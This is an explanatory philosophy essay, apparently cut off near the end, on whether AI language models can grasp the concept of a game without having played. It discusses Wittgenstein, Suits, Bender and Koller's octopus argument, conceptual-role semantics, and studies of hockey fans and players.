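# Can an AI learn what a game is, or what leisure is, without ever having played?

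## What a game is and what it takes to have a concept

A concept lets someone sort cases, draw inferences and judge new instances of a kind of thing. A person who has the concept of a bird can pick out birds, expects an unfamiliar one to fly, and has some idea how to classify a penguin. The concept of a game is abstract and harder to explain. Chess, tag and golf don't look or sound alike, and most people learn the word at an age when they already play.

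The concept of a game is a useful test of whether artificial intelligence can learn a concept without lived experience. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that such a concept depends on that experience, so a system that has no body and has never played can only repeat what players say. Others hold that the text players write, along with records of how they play, contains enough structure for a machine to learn the concept. The debate is mostly about large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn by predicting the next piece of text. Leisure, the freedom to do things for their own sake, poses the same problem, but it has no rulebook for a machine to learn from.

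Both sides need some account of what there is to learn, and the two best-known accounts of games conflict.

### Games as a family

The more famous one comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (2009; first published in 1953). In section 66 he asks what board games, card games, ball games and athletic games have in common. He warns against assuming that they must share something because we use one word for them all, and advises looking to see whether they do. He questions whether all games are entertaining by comparing chess with noughts and crosses. Nor do all games involve competition, or winning and losing. Patience has no opponent, and a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. The roles of luck and skill vary between games, and skill at chess differs from skill at tennis. Singing and dancing games are amusing but lack most of the other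 features.

Wittgenstein finds that games are connected by a network of likenesses that overlap and cross. In section 67 he calls these family resemblances, because relatives may resemble one another in build, eye colour or gait without all sharing any one trait. He also compares the concept to a thread, whose strength comes from many overlapping fibres although no single fibre runs its whole length. A New Statesman (2019) essay gives a modern example, in which Tetris resembles football in one way, football resembles Scrabble in another, and Scrabble resembles golf in a third. Wittgenstein dismisses the reply that all games share the property of having at least one feature from the list as playing with a word.

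In sections 68 to 71, Wittgenstein accepts that a concept whose instances share no common feature may also have no fixed boundary. Nobody has drawn a boundary for "game", and the lack of one has never bothered people who use the word. Tennis has no rule for how high a player may throw the ball, yet it is still a game with rules. The logician Gottlob Frege had compared a concept to a region and held that a region without clear boundaries is not a region at all. Wittgenstein replies that telling someone in a city square to stay "roughly here", with a wave of the hand, works well. People can draw a boundary for a special purpose, just as they can define a pace as 75 cm, but the pace was already a usable measure before they defined it.

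Wittgenstein thinks we would teach someone the word "game" by describing some games and adding that these and similar things are called games. He denies that the examples stand in for a definition the teacher has in mind but cannot put into words. The learner has to go on to use the examples in a particular way, and may misunderstand them, but a learner can misunderstand a definition too. He imagines someone asking him to show the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the person objects, "I didn't mean that sort of game." The objection seems fair even if the person had not thought of dice when making the request.

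### Suits's definition

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that Wittgenstein had given up too early on defining games. Sandis (2021), in *Family Games*, describes Suits as the most famous of Wittgenstein's detractors on this point. Jesper Juul, in *Ring a Ring o' Roses as a Game*, quotes Suits's complaint that Wittgenstein did look, but had decided beforehand that games are indefinable, so "his look was fleeting". Suits (1967) took up the question in a journal article, *What Is a Game?*, and later put his answer into *The Grasshopper* (1978), a comic dialogue in which Aesop's grasshopper, about to starve, defends a life of playing games.

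In an essay on sport, Suits (1973) names four elements of game-playing: a goal, means of achieving it, rules, and an attitude. He claims that these give necessary and sufficient conditions, so that something is a case of game-playing exactly when it has all four.

The goal in golf is for a ball to be in a hole in the ground, a state of affairs one can describe without mentioning golf. The permitted means are strokes with a club. The rules forbid more efficient ways, such as carrying the ball by hand or moving it to a better spot before the next stroke. The golfer accepts the rules because without them there would be no golf to play, and Suits calls her acceptance the lusory attitude, from the Latin *ludus*, game. His short version is that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", though Liam Mitchell warns against taking this out of context.

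Whether someone is playing a game depends a good deal on their attitude. In a passage from the dialogue in Broadview Press' *Philosophizing About Games*, a man who wants to reach C for a concert cannot see why anyone should stop him from going through B. His companion wants to get from A to C without going through B, and before Robinson does. It turns out that the officials must have thought the concert-goer was in the race. If he had taken the long way to look at the view, an observer would have seen two men on the same road, but only his companion would have been playing a game.

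The rules also help define winning. First Things' *Rule-Governed Games* quotes an argument that a golfer who lies about her score may receive the trophy but has not won. In most practical activities, by contrast, a person can break a rule and still get what she was after.

*On the Concept of a Game* argues that Suits's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for being a game. Suits excluded diving and figure skating as aesthetic performances, but Hurka (2015), in *On Judged Sports*, answers that they are both performances and games. Henning Eichberg, in *Do we need a definition of games?*, raises children's games of rhyme and dance. Ring-a-ring o' roses does look like a problem for Suits, because the children all fall down at the end and no rule stops them from doing so more efficiently. Contestants who play under threat also follow the rules for a reason unrelated to making the game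 possible, yet it sounds odd to say that they are not playing. Juul objects to Wittgenstein that his examples obviously do share something, since in all of them people take part in a socially defined activity. That is true, but it is also true of weddings, so this feature does not distinguish games from other activities.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Wittgenstein allows that somebody could draw a sharp boundary around games; he denies only that it would be the one he himself had always meant to draw (section 76). What makes something a game is also a different question from how people decide whether it is one. Nicholas Shea's encyclopedia entry *Concepts* (2024) reports that satisfying definitions exist for only a few concepts and that the experimental evidence counts against people using definitions to sort things. People seem to use a changing mixture of prototypes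 (sets of typical properties, an idea that the psychologist Eleanor Rosch took from Wittgenstein), remembered examples and bits of theory, depending on the occasion. So the evidence favours Wittgenstein on how people sort things, but Suits could still be right about what makes something a game.

### What the disagreement means for a machine

If Suits is right, the concept of a game can be stated in a sentence, and any model that has read enough philosophy has seen that sentence many times. But reading the definition is not enough to be able to use it. Suppose a stock trader buys shares only in companies whose names begin with Q. To decide whether he is playing a game, we have to work out why he accepts the limit. He may be superstitious, his employer may insist on it, or he may want to see if he can still make money that way. Suits's definition is short because it relies on a motive. Anyone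 who thinks that only a creature with such motives can understand them will say that a machine can learn very little from the definition.

If Wittgenstein is right, no sentence can define "game", and people pass the concept on through examples and practice. This may be less of a problem for a system that only reads than it seems, because the examples he mentions are largely descriptions of games, which are common in text.

 

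Text may leave out the training in how to go on from the examples. In section 54 Wittgenstein remarks that an observer can sometimes read the rules of a game off the way people play it. The players' behaviour helps the observer tell mistakes from correct play, much as one can see someone correct a slip of the tongue without knowing the language. A bare record of moves omits these reactions, such as wincing at a mistake. Wittgenstein's account leaves open whether a learner can do without them, but experiments can settle the question.

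### Five abilities

Wittgenstein also asks what it means to know what a game is. In section 75 he suggests that his explanations fully express this knowledge: he can describe games of various kinds, show how to construct others by analogy, and say that he would hardly call this or that a game. In section 78 he compares knowing how high Mont Blanc is, how people use the word "game", and how a clarinet sounds. Someone who knows the height can say it, but someone who knows the sound may be unable to put it into words. Much of the argument about machines depends on how far knowing what a game is resembles knowing how a clarinet sounds.

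"Having the concept" can mean at least five abilities, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

1. Sorting cases. Someone hears of a chess match, a fire drill and a wedding, and picks out the game.

2. Explaining and inferring. Someone can say why carrying the ball to the hole would spoil golf, or conclude that a player who secretly broke the rules did not really win. Some philosophers take the content of a concept to be its inferential role, the set of inferences that lead to it and from it.

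3. Judging new cases. Someone meets an activity that nobody has classified, such as the trader's, and judges whether it is a game, or meets an unfamiliar game and works out what counts as winning.

4. Taking part. Someone makes legal and sensible moves. On Suits's stricter standard, she must also accept the rules for the sake of the game, which her moves alone will not show.

5. Knowing what playing is like. Someone knows the tension of a close finish, or the tedium of a board game that will not end, from having been through it.

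People have these abilities in different proportions. A toddler can take part in peekaboo without being able to explain anything about it. People can also have a concept while being wrong about some of it. Shea repeats a well-known example of a patient who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles, but whose concept still refers to inflammation of the joints.

Shea's entry helps clarify the disagreement over the fifth ability. He uses "concept" only for a mental representation that refers to something and that a thinker can recombine with others in deliberate thought. He calls the information that comes with a concept "conceptions", and these include images and feelings, such as the awe that goes with the concept of a cathedral. On that usage, a person who does not know what playing is like lacks some of the conceptions that players have but may still have the concept. Someone who counts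 the feeling as part of the concept would say that this person does not fully have it.

Researchers had to choose among such standards long before LLMs. Shea writes that researchers studying animals often ask whether behaviour generalises across a category, or whether the animal can learn an abstract relation such as same and different. Many theorists set a stricter standard, free recombination, under which anyone who can think that Anji loves Bryce must also be able to think that Bryce loves Anji. Infants keep track of objects in their first year, but it is unclear whether the representations they use are concepts. Brain injury can separate abilities that usually go together, as in patients with anomia, who cannot name an object but still understand what it is and what it is for. Even free recombination is a provisional standard. In The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*,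 Shea explains that he picked out concepts by pointing to instances, and that free recombination might turn out not to be necessary.

*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a preprint of a talk that has not been peer reviewed, proposes that the methods scientists devised for animals, children and patients can be used to test AI. It also claims that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system. If that is correct, these methods need to be applied to AI carefully. A child who sorts games correctly can probably also join in one, so a sorting test gives some evidence of the child's other abilities, but a model's abilities each need to be tested separately.

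### A body, a history of play, and enjoyment

The phrase "has never played" can refer to three different things that an AI may lack: a body, a history of play, and enjoyment. An embodied agent perceives and acts through a body and bears the consequences, as a tennis player does when she mistimes a shot and twists an ankle. A history of play consists of past games in which the system itself chose the moves and those moves had consequences.

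A body, a history of play, the lusory attitude and enjoyment do not always occur together. A warehouse robot has a body of sorts and has never played anything. A chess program that learned by playing against itself has a long history of play but no body that matters to chess. A professional golfer in a bad season has the body and the history, and may enjoy none of it. She can still have the lusory attitude, because she can accept the rules for the sake of golf without enjoying the game. Enjoyment is also the hardest of these to check in a machine, because there is no agreed test for it.

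The ability in question determines which of the things an AI lacks are relevant. It is hard to see why an AI would need a body to tell that chess is a game and a fire drill is not. Knowing what it is like to run for a drop shot plausibly does require a body, and the argument that experience is necessary is persuasive mostly because of cases like this.

### Two theories of learning, and how LLMs learn

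Grounded cognition is the view that concepts are built from sensory, motor, emotional and social experience and partly re-enact it. On this view, thinking about tennis involves repeating some of the brain activity that occurs when someone sees or plays it. The strong version holds that concepts are just these re-enactments. Shea reports evidence against the strong version. Some patients who have lost the relevant motor abilities can still name a picture of a hammer and say what people use hammers for. The weaker claim, that sensory and motor information is an important part of what a concept gives access to, has much better support.

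Distributional learning means learning what words mean from how they occur with other words. "Game" appears near "win", "rules" and "score" when it means something people play, and near other words when it means meat such as venison. Shea calls distributional learning the basic principle at work in LLMs. He notes that the resulting arrangement of words may in some cases mirror structure in the world, such as the relations between colours, but that this does not imply that the models understand what they represent.

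To train a language model, developers cut a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network gives a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty for each guess is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. After each batch of guesses, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the penalty. The network tends to pick up whatever helps prediction, from spelling to the fact that someone who is two sets down is probably playing tennis. Developers then usually train the model further on sample answers and on people's judgments of which of two answers is better.

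Few leading models now learn from text alone. Many also train on images, which a separate part of the network converts into a form the model can process alongside words. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks include mathematics and programming, and some take place in game-like environments, where the model acts, observes the result and acts again.

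When a current model plays an unfamiliar game well, that does not show that text was enough, because pictures or practice may have contributed. The model may also have played before, at least if a history of play requires only choices, outcomes and some lasting effect on the player.

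## The argument from lived experience: a tennis player, a chess player and a chess program

A chess program may have chosen the moves in millions of games and won or lost by them, but some philosophers deny that it has played even one. Their reasons come from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that describes experience from the point of view of the person who has it. The same reasons would apply to a language model that had read everything ever written about chess.

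### What happens to a player

The phenomenologist starts with tennis, where a player has to follow the speed and direction of the ball while watching where his opponent is standing and guessing what she means to do. He runs, swings and plans his next shot before the last one has landed. He gets tired and annoyed with himself, and sometimes he is so absorbed that he notices only the rally. His opponent has much the same experience. On this account, their running and hitting is a tennis match only because both players treat it as something they are doing together.

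Chess is less physical than tennis, but players still look at the board, move the pieces by hand, listen to the clock and study their opponent's face. The phenomenologist puts more weight on the player's curiosity about a position, surprise at a reply and pleasure in an elegant idea.

The argument is supposed to show that someone who hits a ball against a wall is practising, not playing tennis, because the wall has no aims or feelings and cannot adapt to her. It is also supposed to show that someone who uses a chess computer is only testing or analysing, not playing chess, because the computer has no aims or feelings. The phenomenologist then says that talking to a chatbot is like hitting a ball against a wall.

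The verdict about the wall is easy to accept, but it doesn't need any phenomenology. Tennis has a server, a receiver and a score, and a wall can't serve. Hitting a ball against it may still be another kind of game, like the one Wittgenstein's child plays with a ball.

The verdict about the chess computer is much harder to believe. Suppose a woman plays chess online, agonises over the endgame, wins, and learns the next day that her opponent was a program. The phenomenologist has to say that she was not playing chess, although she did and felt exactly what she would have against a person. Chess seems to need only two sides that make legal moves, whereas a conversation needs two people who understand each other, so her case seems different from that of someone who talks into a dead phone line and thinks she is having a conversation. People don't always feel detached when they play a machine,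 either, and Garry Kasparov did not appear to when he lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997.

The phenomenologist also defines a player as an agent that can act intentionally, and allows that such an agent might be artificial. Existing programs fail this definition only if computers have no intentional states, which are states that are *about* something, such as beliefs and desires. The phenomenologist claims that they have none, but gives weak reasons: that brains are vastly more complex than computers, that chatbots state falsehoods with confidence, and that we have too little experience of machines to credit them with minds as we credit other people. The last is a reason to suspend judgment, not to conclude that machines have no minds. The description of tennis is good, but the case against the machine rests on a general view about computers that someone could hold without having thought about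 games.

### Strategies and players

The program may not have been playing chess, even if the woman was. The game designer Frank Lantz, in *how to play a game*, has a better argument for this than the phenomenologist. He imagines a card that lists the best move for every hand in blackjack. A person who follows the card is playing blackjack, but the card isn't, because a strategy is something players use. The dealer isn't playing either, because the rules fix everything she does. If she forgot to stop at 17, the players could demand a reset. Lantz thinks the casino, strangely, does play, since it chooses to offer the game, sets the stakes, notices the results and can quit. He also counts as players a small child who barely understands the rules and a dog playing fetch.

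Lantz puts the best game programs in the same category as the card. His evidence is a trick that lets even a mediocre amateur beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player. KataGo can lose to the trick over and over without registering that anything is wrong. Lantz expected its developers to notice the losses, care about them and do something different, which in his view is what playing a game looks like. A friend of his objected that by this standard an aeroplane doesn't fly, because it doesn't flap its wings.

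Lantz has found a real difference between being good at moves and knowing that a game is going on, though the friend is right that Deep Blue was brilliant at chess. Lantz asks whether a thing can tell the game apart from other things and respond to how the game is going. This standard differs from the phenomenologist's, since a casino meets it even though it has no body and it is odd to suppose that the company feels anything. A language model does better than KataGo on the first part of the standard, because it can tell blackjack from gin rummy. Lantz says the card could never do that, though he adds that a very large card perhaps could.

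It is harder to say whether a model can mind losing. The philosopher Alva Noë thinks that no computer minds anything. In Aeon's *Can computers think?*, he describes human beings as creatures of disturbance, who always have a pebble in the shoe, and holds that without disturbance there would be "no language, no games, no goals". Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines* connects this with a reply by Noë, Goddu and Thompson, who argue that models are tools that carry out our tasks and have none of their own. Noë could say that the casino only seems to be a counterexample, because its owners are the ones who mind. But if he is right, a machine has no goals and no world of any kind, which is a more basic lack than never having played.

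### The argument in premises

Someone might understand games perfectly well without ever playing one, so none of this shows that a model lacks the concept of a game. That conclusion also requires a claim about concepts, and the argument for it can run as follows.

1. Having the concept of a game includes knowing what playing is like.

2. Only someone who has played can know what playing is like.

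3. A language model has never played.

4. So a language model does not have the concept of a game.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so anyone who denies it has to reject at least one of them.

If taking part in games is enough to count as having played, the claim that a model has never played is false for self-trained chess programs and some language models. The blogger Stephen Downes writes that LLMs lack experience, but he also thinks that similar systems learn chess and Go by actually playing them. If playing also requires feeling something, models have probably never played, but nobody has a test for this. The argument from lived experience needs this stronger sense of playing, because a player that felt nothing would not learn what playing is like, however many games it finished.

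The claim that only players know what playing is like sounds almost trivial, but I think it is too strict as it stands.

A woman who has never played tennis, but who has run for a bus, waited for exam results and quarrelled with her brother, has felt much of what a tennis player feels and can piece together a fair idea of the rest. Perhaps only games make people care intensely, for an hour, about something they would not otherwise care about at all, such as who has more green tokens, and someone who had never experienced this might not guess that it was possible. A more careful premise would require only that a person has felt something of the right sort, in play or elsewhere. It would still exclude a model that has never felt anything, but because of its lack of feeling rather than its lack of play.

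Most of the dispute is over the remaining premise, that the concept includes knowing what playing is like. This premise gets some support from grounded cognition, the view that people understand words through what their bodies can do, perceive and feel. A psychologist and a doctoral student in cognitive science argue for this view in a GPT-4-era essay for The Conversation. Anyone who knows what a paper sandwich wrapper is also knows they could scrunch it into a ball for a game of hoops, or cover their hair with it. The psychologist J. J. Gibson called such possibilities affordances, the uses a thing offers a creature with a particular body.

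The essay describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-3 on unusual uses of objects. GPT-3 chose a stone over a paper map for fanning coals, and a hairpin over a warm thermos for smoothing a skirt. Its successor GPT-4, which had also trained on images, answered these questions correctly, but it answered that a cup with its bottom cut off would hold water better than a lightbulb with its bottom cut off. The two writers suggest that GPT-4 improved because of its size, its training on images or earlier exposure to the questions. Whatever the cause, GPT-4 had no body either, so the improvement counts against the idea that such judgments require one. The test also concerns which object would work, and one can know that without knowing what it is like to smooth a skirt.

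Golf and patience have no movement in common, so grounded cognition would have to base the concept of a game on shared emotional and social experience, such as wanting to win or waiting for one's turn. It is plausible that people learn the concept this way, since children play for years before they can explain what a game is. But the way people usually learn a concept need not be part of it. Many children learn to count on their fingers, even though the number seven does not involve fingers. The premise is true only if there is nothing to know about games without the experience of playing, just as there is nothing to know about how a clarinet sounds without the sound. Yet someone who did not know what playing feels like could still tell a match from a fire drill and explain why cheating spoils a match.

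### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known argument that language models cannot learn meaning, and it does not mention feelings. They distinguish form, the observable side of language such as marks on a page, from meaning, which links form to something outside language. They define meaning as a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that a speaker can use *e* to evoke. Understanding an expression means getting from *e* to *i*. A second relation, *C* ⊆ *E* × *S*, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning *s*, which stays the same across occasions. A listener works out *s* from *e*, then uses what she knows about the speaker and the situation to guess *i*.

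A model trained only to predict text is given members of *E* but never members of *I* or *S*. Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn how *E* relates to either one, however much text it is trained on.

They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and message each other through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well, but when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only send something like "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that in reply to similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has never seen a stick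 or a bear, and cannot help.

Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model of the time, and got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot gives usable advice. That is some evidence against their claim that a system without meaning would give itself away, but it is not a clean test, because current models have usually been trained on pictures and human feedback as well as text. A current model has also been trained on what thousands of people wrote about bears, whereas the octopus saw only two people's messages. Bender and Koller deny that quantity matters. They argue that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But they already allow that it generalises across similar words, so it wouldn't need to memorise every reply.

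The story is also less convincing for games than for coconuts. Suppose that A and B spend their evenings playing chess over the cable. If the octopus cuts in and sends a legal move, it has made that move, whereas sending the word "coconut" does not produce a coconut. It needs no board, because the messages are enough to carry on the game. It may still not know why A and B send them, since they could be sending the same moves to test the line. Bender and Koller's definition of meaning includes this purpose, and Suits would want to know it before calling the exchange a game. But the octopus also reads A moaning about her lost queen and B proposing one more game before bed. Once it has joined in, it can test its guesses, since A will presumably object if it proposes a rematch in the middle of a game.

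Bender and Koller accept that a learner given more than form might learn some meaning. In another of their examples, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and then has to run a program. They call the test ridiculous because the model has never seen what any program does with an input. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes unit tests, which list inputs with the correct outputs. Bender and Koller grant that this is a weak form of grounding, but add that a developer would first have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret the tests. Game records have a similar feature, since they usually end with the result. Bender and Koller also allow that photographs paired with text, or dialogues marked for success, could help. So even if their argument is sound, it applies only partly to models that learn from pictures and practice.

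### Meaning from the relations between concepts

Other researchers reject the definition of meaning that the octopus story depends on. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning comes mostly from how concepts relate to one another. They call this conceptual role, and it is close to what other philosophers call inferential role. People understand "justice" and "wit" though there is nothing to point to, and they understand "perpetual motion machine" though no such machine could exist.

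Piantadosi and Hill argue that even a postage stamp gets its meaning from how it is used, not from the objects people have seen. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, or larger than a house, and intelligent ants could use a scent. We would recognise all of these as stamps because someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter so that it will be delivered. When credit cards gave people a new way to pay for stamps, nobody had to relearn what a stamp was. Piantadosi and Hill make the same point about *f* = *ma*, the law that force equals mass times acceleration. Few people can say what force or mass ultimately is, but they can think about the equation because they know how the three quantities are related.

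The concept of a game seems closer to that of a postage stamp than to that of a coconut, because games have no characteristic look and people recognise a new one by how its rules, aims and players relate to one another. On this view, a model that connects "game" in the right ways with "rule", "win", "cheat" and "voluntary" has learned a good part of the concept.

Piantadosi and Hill treat it as an empirical question whether prediction can teach a model these connections. They think it can, because people's concepts shaped the text, much as gravity shapes the moon's movement, from which astronomers can infer gravity. They also cite a mathematical result about dynamical systems, which change over time according to fixed laws. Suppose a system has several quantities that vary together, but an observer can measure only one of them, *s*. From her readings she can build a list of points (*s*(*t*),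 *s*(*t* − *τ*), *s*(*t* − 2*τ*), …), where *τ* is a fixed delay. Under suitable conditions, and with enough delayed readings in each point, the points trace out a shape equivalent to that of the whole system's behaviour, apart from stretching and bending. Measurements of one quantity can therefore contain information about the whole system. They suggest that text may similarly be a partial record of thought from which a learner can recover some of the structure.

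The theorem doesn't guarantee anything about people, who are not simple systems with fixed laws, and Piantadosi and Hill use it mainly to show that our intuitions about what text can teach are unreliable. It also suggests a limit to their reply. The observer recovers the shape but can't tell from it whether the quantities are temperatures or voltages. Similarly, a model might learn the whole pattern of how tension rises towards the end of a close match and turns into relief or disappointment, without anything in it feeling tense.

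A defender of the argument from experience can add that if the role of "game" in human thought includes its links to wanting and enjoying, a learner without those states lacks part of the role. Piantadosi and Hill would probably agree. They count reference as one optional aspect of a concept's role, alongside aspects like colour and valence (how good or bad something seems), and they say that models lack knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's use of words. They add that experience of acting and perceiving as we do may give machines the richest understanding. But they think concepts grow richer by degrees. People had the concept of water before chemistry added to it by showing that water is H₂O. If concepts of games are like this, the argument from experience can show at most that a model's concept is poorer than a player's.

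Another reply is that a model can inherit reference from a community of speakers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that people can refer to the mathematician Peano, whom they never met, because they belong to a community in which his name has a history of use. A model that learned from that community's writing may inherit the reference in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject this kind of reply because they hold that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, which LLMs cannot plausibly have. Either way, the dispute has little to do with what playing is like, since a person can inherit the word "polo" and use it to refer to the game without knowing how it feels to play.

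Researchers who build language systems have been as divided as the philosophers. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which respondents split about evenly over whether text alone could give a model more than a trivial understanding of language.

### What players write down

Players write about their experience of games in memoirs, match reports and reviews. A model trained on this writing is learning from experience, though the experience is someone else's. Durt, Froese and Fuchs argue that human experience and understanding play a part in the text that LLMs produce. *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* offers a related explanation of why models do so well without being in the situations they write about. On this account, the patterns they take from human language use serve as "co-texts", surrounding text that makes up for the missing context.

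One objection is that the written record is incomplete. In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) criticise what they call the assumption of data completeness, and the assumption that a language is a complete thing that a model could capture. They have a point about games, because people seldom write down what every player already knows, such as how long one can reasonably take over a move. Still, people do write about these things when something goes wrong. Gaps in the record are a reason to expect particular mistakes from a model, but they don't show that it has learned nothing.

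A more serious difficulty is that writers rely on their readers' experience. When a tennis player writes that the third set felt endless, she expects readers to remember some long afternoon of their own. In *Alone Together*, Beran discusses a similar problem with music. What a listener hears in a piece can be almost private, and people who talk about it come to understand each other through trust and a willingness to reach out. Beran finds that conversations with ChatGPT lack this basis, but he presents this as a point about our present concepts, not about whether chatbots have minds.

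How much this matters depends on the ability in question. A reader who has never been tired can infer from the sentence about the third set that the player was probably losing concentration and would have welcomed a quick end. But it is hard to see how more sentences of the same kind could give that reader the experience of a long afternoon's play. The players' accounts are therefore good evidence against the claim that a model cannot explain or predict what players do, but they do little to rebut the claim that it doesn't know what playing is like.

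### Watching others play

A model that reads about games is in some ways like a person who has only watched them. In section 31 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein considers what a learner must already know for the words "This is the king" to explain a chess piece to him. The learner might have learned all the rules without ever seeing a piece, or he might never have learned or stated any rules, but picked up simple board games by watching and then moved on to harder ones. The words can also be an explanation for a beginner who doesn't know chess, provided that he knows what a piece in a game is. For Wittgenstein, this requires having played other games *or* having watched other people play and understood.

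Vinten (2013), in *§31*, gives a stricter summary, that the learner must already have mastered the relevant game. He quotes the philosopher David Stern, who argues that nobody could learn a first language just by having people point at things and name them, because the learner would already need to know how names work. But Wittgenstein does not require the learner to have played. He allows watching, provided the watcher understands, and the disagreement about machines is over whether one could meet that condition.

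Bender and Koller cite some evidence that watching is not enough for young children to learn language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Babies in English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds from a live speaker, but not from television or radio. Toddlers learned a new word when an adult was attending to the same object as they were, but not when the speaker was behind a screen. Bender and Koller infer that we should not expect machines to learn meaning from form alone either. The inference is weak because these studies concern how small children direct their attention. Bender and Koller also accept that language models have learned a great deal of grammar from text alone, which no child could do. An older child who already has a language can learn a lot about a game by watching it.

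Both sides also appeal to Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. Supporters of language models argue that use leaves patterns in text, which a model learns. Piantadosi and Hill cite him for the view that reference matters little to meaning, though they don't go as far as he does. Bender and Koller answer that "use" meant what people do with words when they want something from each other, not the distribution of words in a collection of text. Franke, in *LLM forms of life*, likewise says that LLMs do not speak a language in Wittgenstein's wide sense, because that means taking part in shared practices such as informing and debating. This is the better reading of Wittgenstein, who compared speaking to playing because both are activities. But it is less decisive than it seems, because a chatbot that answers questions and accepts corrections does at least some of what people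 do with words.

Philosophers were arguing over Wittgenstein and machines long before LLMs existed. Penco (2024), in *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence*, sorts them into antagonists, who use his work against AI, and compatibilists, of whom Penco is one. Hubert Dreyfus, an antagonist, argued that language depends on a form of life, a shared way of living, and that nobody can program one. Neumayer replied that people might come to include robots in their form of life. In 1974 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, borrowed from Wittgenstein to explain how we can feel we know what a game is yet be unable to define it. He proposed that a machine could store typical situations with default assumptions, which it would revise when a case didn't fit.

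Wittgenstein remarks in section 360 that we say only of a human being, and of what is like one, that it thinks. Penco reports that Casey reconstructs this as an argument that machines cannot think because they are not sufficiently like human beings. Casey points out that the argument needs a stronger premise, that machines could *never* be sufficiently like human beings, which is hard to establish in advance. Without that premise, whether a particular machine can think is an empirical question, and people also have to decide how much likeness is enough. A similar argument that machines cannot watch a game with understanding would need the same premise.

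## People who lack the experience: hockey fans and people born blind

If having a concept requires first-hand experience, people without that experience should lack the concept. Psychologists can test this by studying people who have followed a sport for years without playing it, and people who were born without arms or born blind.

The review *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* traces the prediction to Aristotle, who held that nobody could think without mental images. Yet people born blind talk like everyone else and show no obvious gaps in what they understand. Experiments can look for gaps that conversation would not reveal.

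### Playing hockey and watching it

*Sports experience changes the neural processing of action language* (Beilock, Lyons and colleagues, 2008) compared three groups of men. Twelve played ice hockey professionally or at the top level of American college sport. Eight were fans who had watched hockey for an average of 13 years but had never played ice or roller hockey. Nine were novices who had neither played nor watched hockey.

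The men lay in a brain scanner and listened to sentences, some about hockey and some about everyday actions such as pushing a doorbell. Afterwards they heard the sentences again, each followed by a drawing of a person, and pressed a button to say whether the sentence had mentioned that person. After "The hockey player finished the shot", the drawing might show a player shooting or a player doing something else. The right answer is yes either way, but someone who understands the sentence should be a little quicker when the drawing matches it. The researchers measured comprehension by this difference in speed.

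All three groups were quicker with matching drawings when the sentences described everyday actions. The hockey sentences produced these average response times:

| Group | Matching drawing | Other drawing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players (12) | 605 ms | 669 ms | 64 ms |
| Fans (8) | 761 ms | 884 ms | 123 ms |
| Novices (9) | 655 ms | 656 ms | 1 ms |

Watching hockey was enough to produce the effect. The difference was larger for the fans than for the players, even as a share of their average response time (about 15% against 10%). The players answered faster than the fans, and Beilock and colleagues suggest that fans have to work harder to call up the right action. But the novices answered almost as fast as the players, so speed alone is a poor sign of knowing hockey.

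The novices also understood more than you would guess from the table. Accuracy averaged 89% and did not depend on experience, so novices knew whom the sentences were about. They apparently didn't picture the action precisely enough for the drawing to help or hinder them. That is a real gap, but it has little to do with whether they know that hockey is a game or can see why tripping an opponent is a foul.

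The brain scans are harder to interpret. The left dorsal premotor cortex, which helps people select well-practised actions, became active in players and fans as they listened to hockey sentences, but not detectably in novices. Novices showed more activity in areas that control movement step by step, and men with more of that activity tended to have a smaller matching effect. Beilock and colleagues conclude that activity in the motor system contributes to understanding. However, they had only 29 participants, and they began by searching the whole brain for areas whose activity correlated with comprehension, which tends to make such links look stronger than they are. The link with experience also depended on ranking fans between novices and players, and the researchers did not find the same correlations when they grouped fans with either of the others or treated playing and watching separately.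 So we can learn little from the scans about how much playing adds to watching. *Motor imagery training to improve language processing*, a later review, still describes the motor system's role in language as not fully understood.

Nobody in the study had read a lot about hockey but never seen it. Such a person would be the closest human equivalent of a model trained only on text. A model also trained on pictures is slightly more like a fan.

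Someone who thinks understanding requires lived experience could accept all of this and point out that the fans had bodies. A fan who has never played hockey has still run, swung a stick and lost his balance on ice, and he may follow a match by silently imitating the players. If watching works that way, it won't help a machine that has no body to imitate them with.

### People born without arms

Psychologists call this unconscious imitation motor simulation. Someone born without arms cannot simulate a throw, because the brain areas that would normally control the arms control other parts of the body instead. If people had to simulate hand actions to understand them, such a person should have difficulty understanding what others do with their hands.

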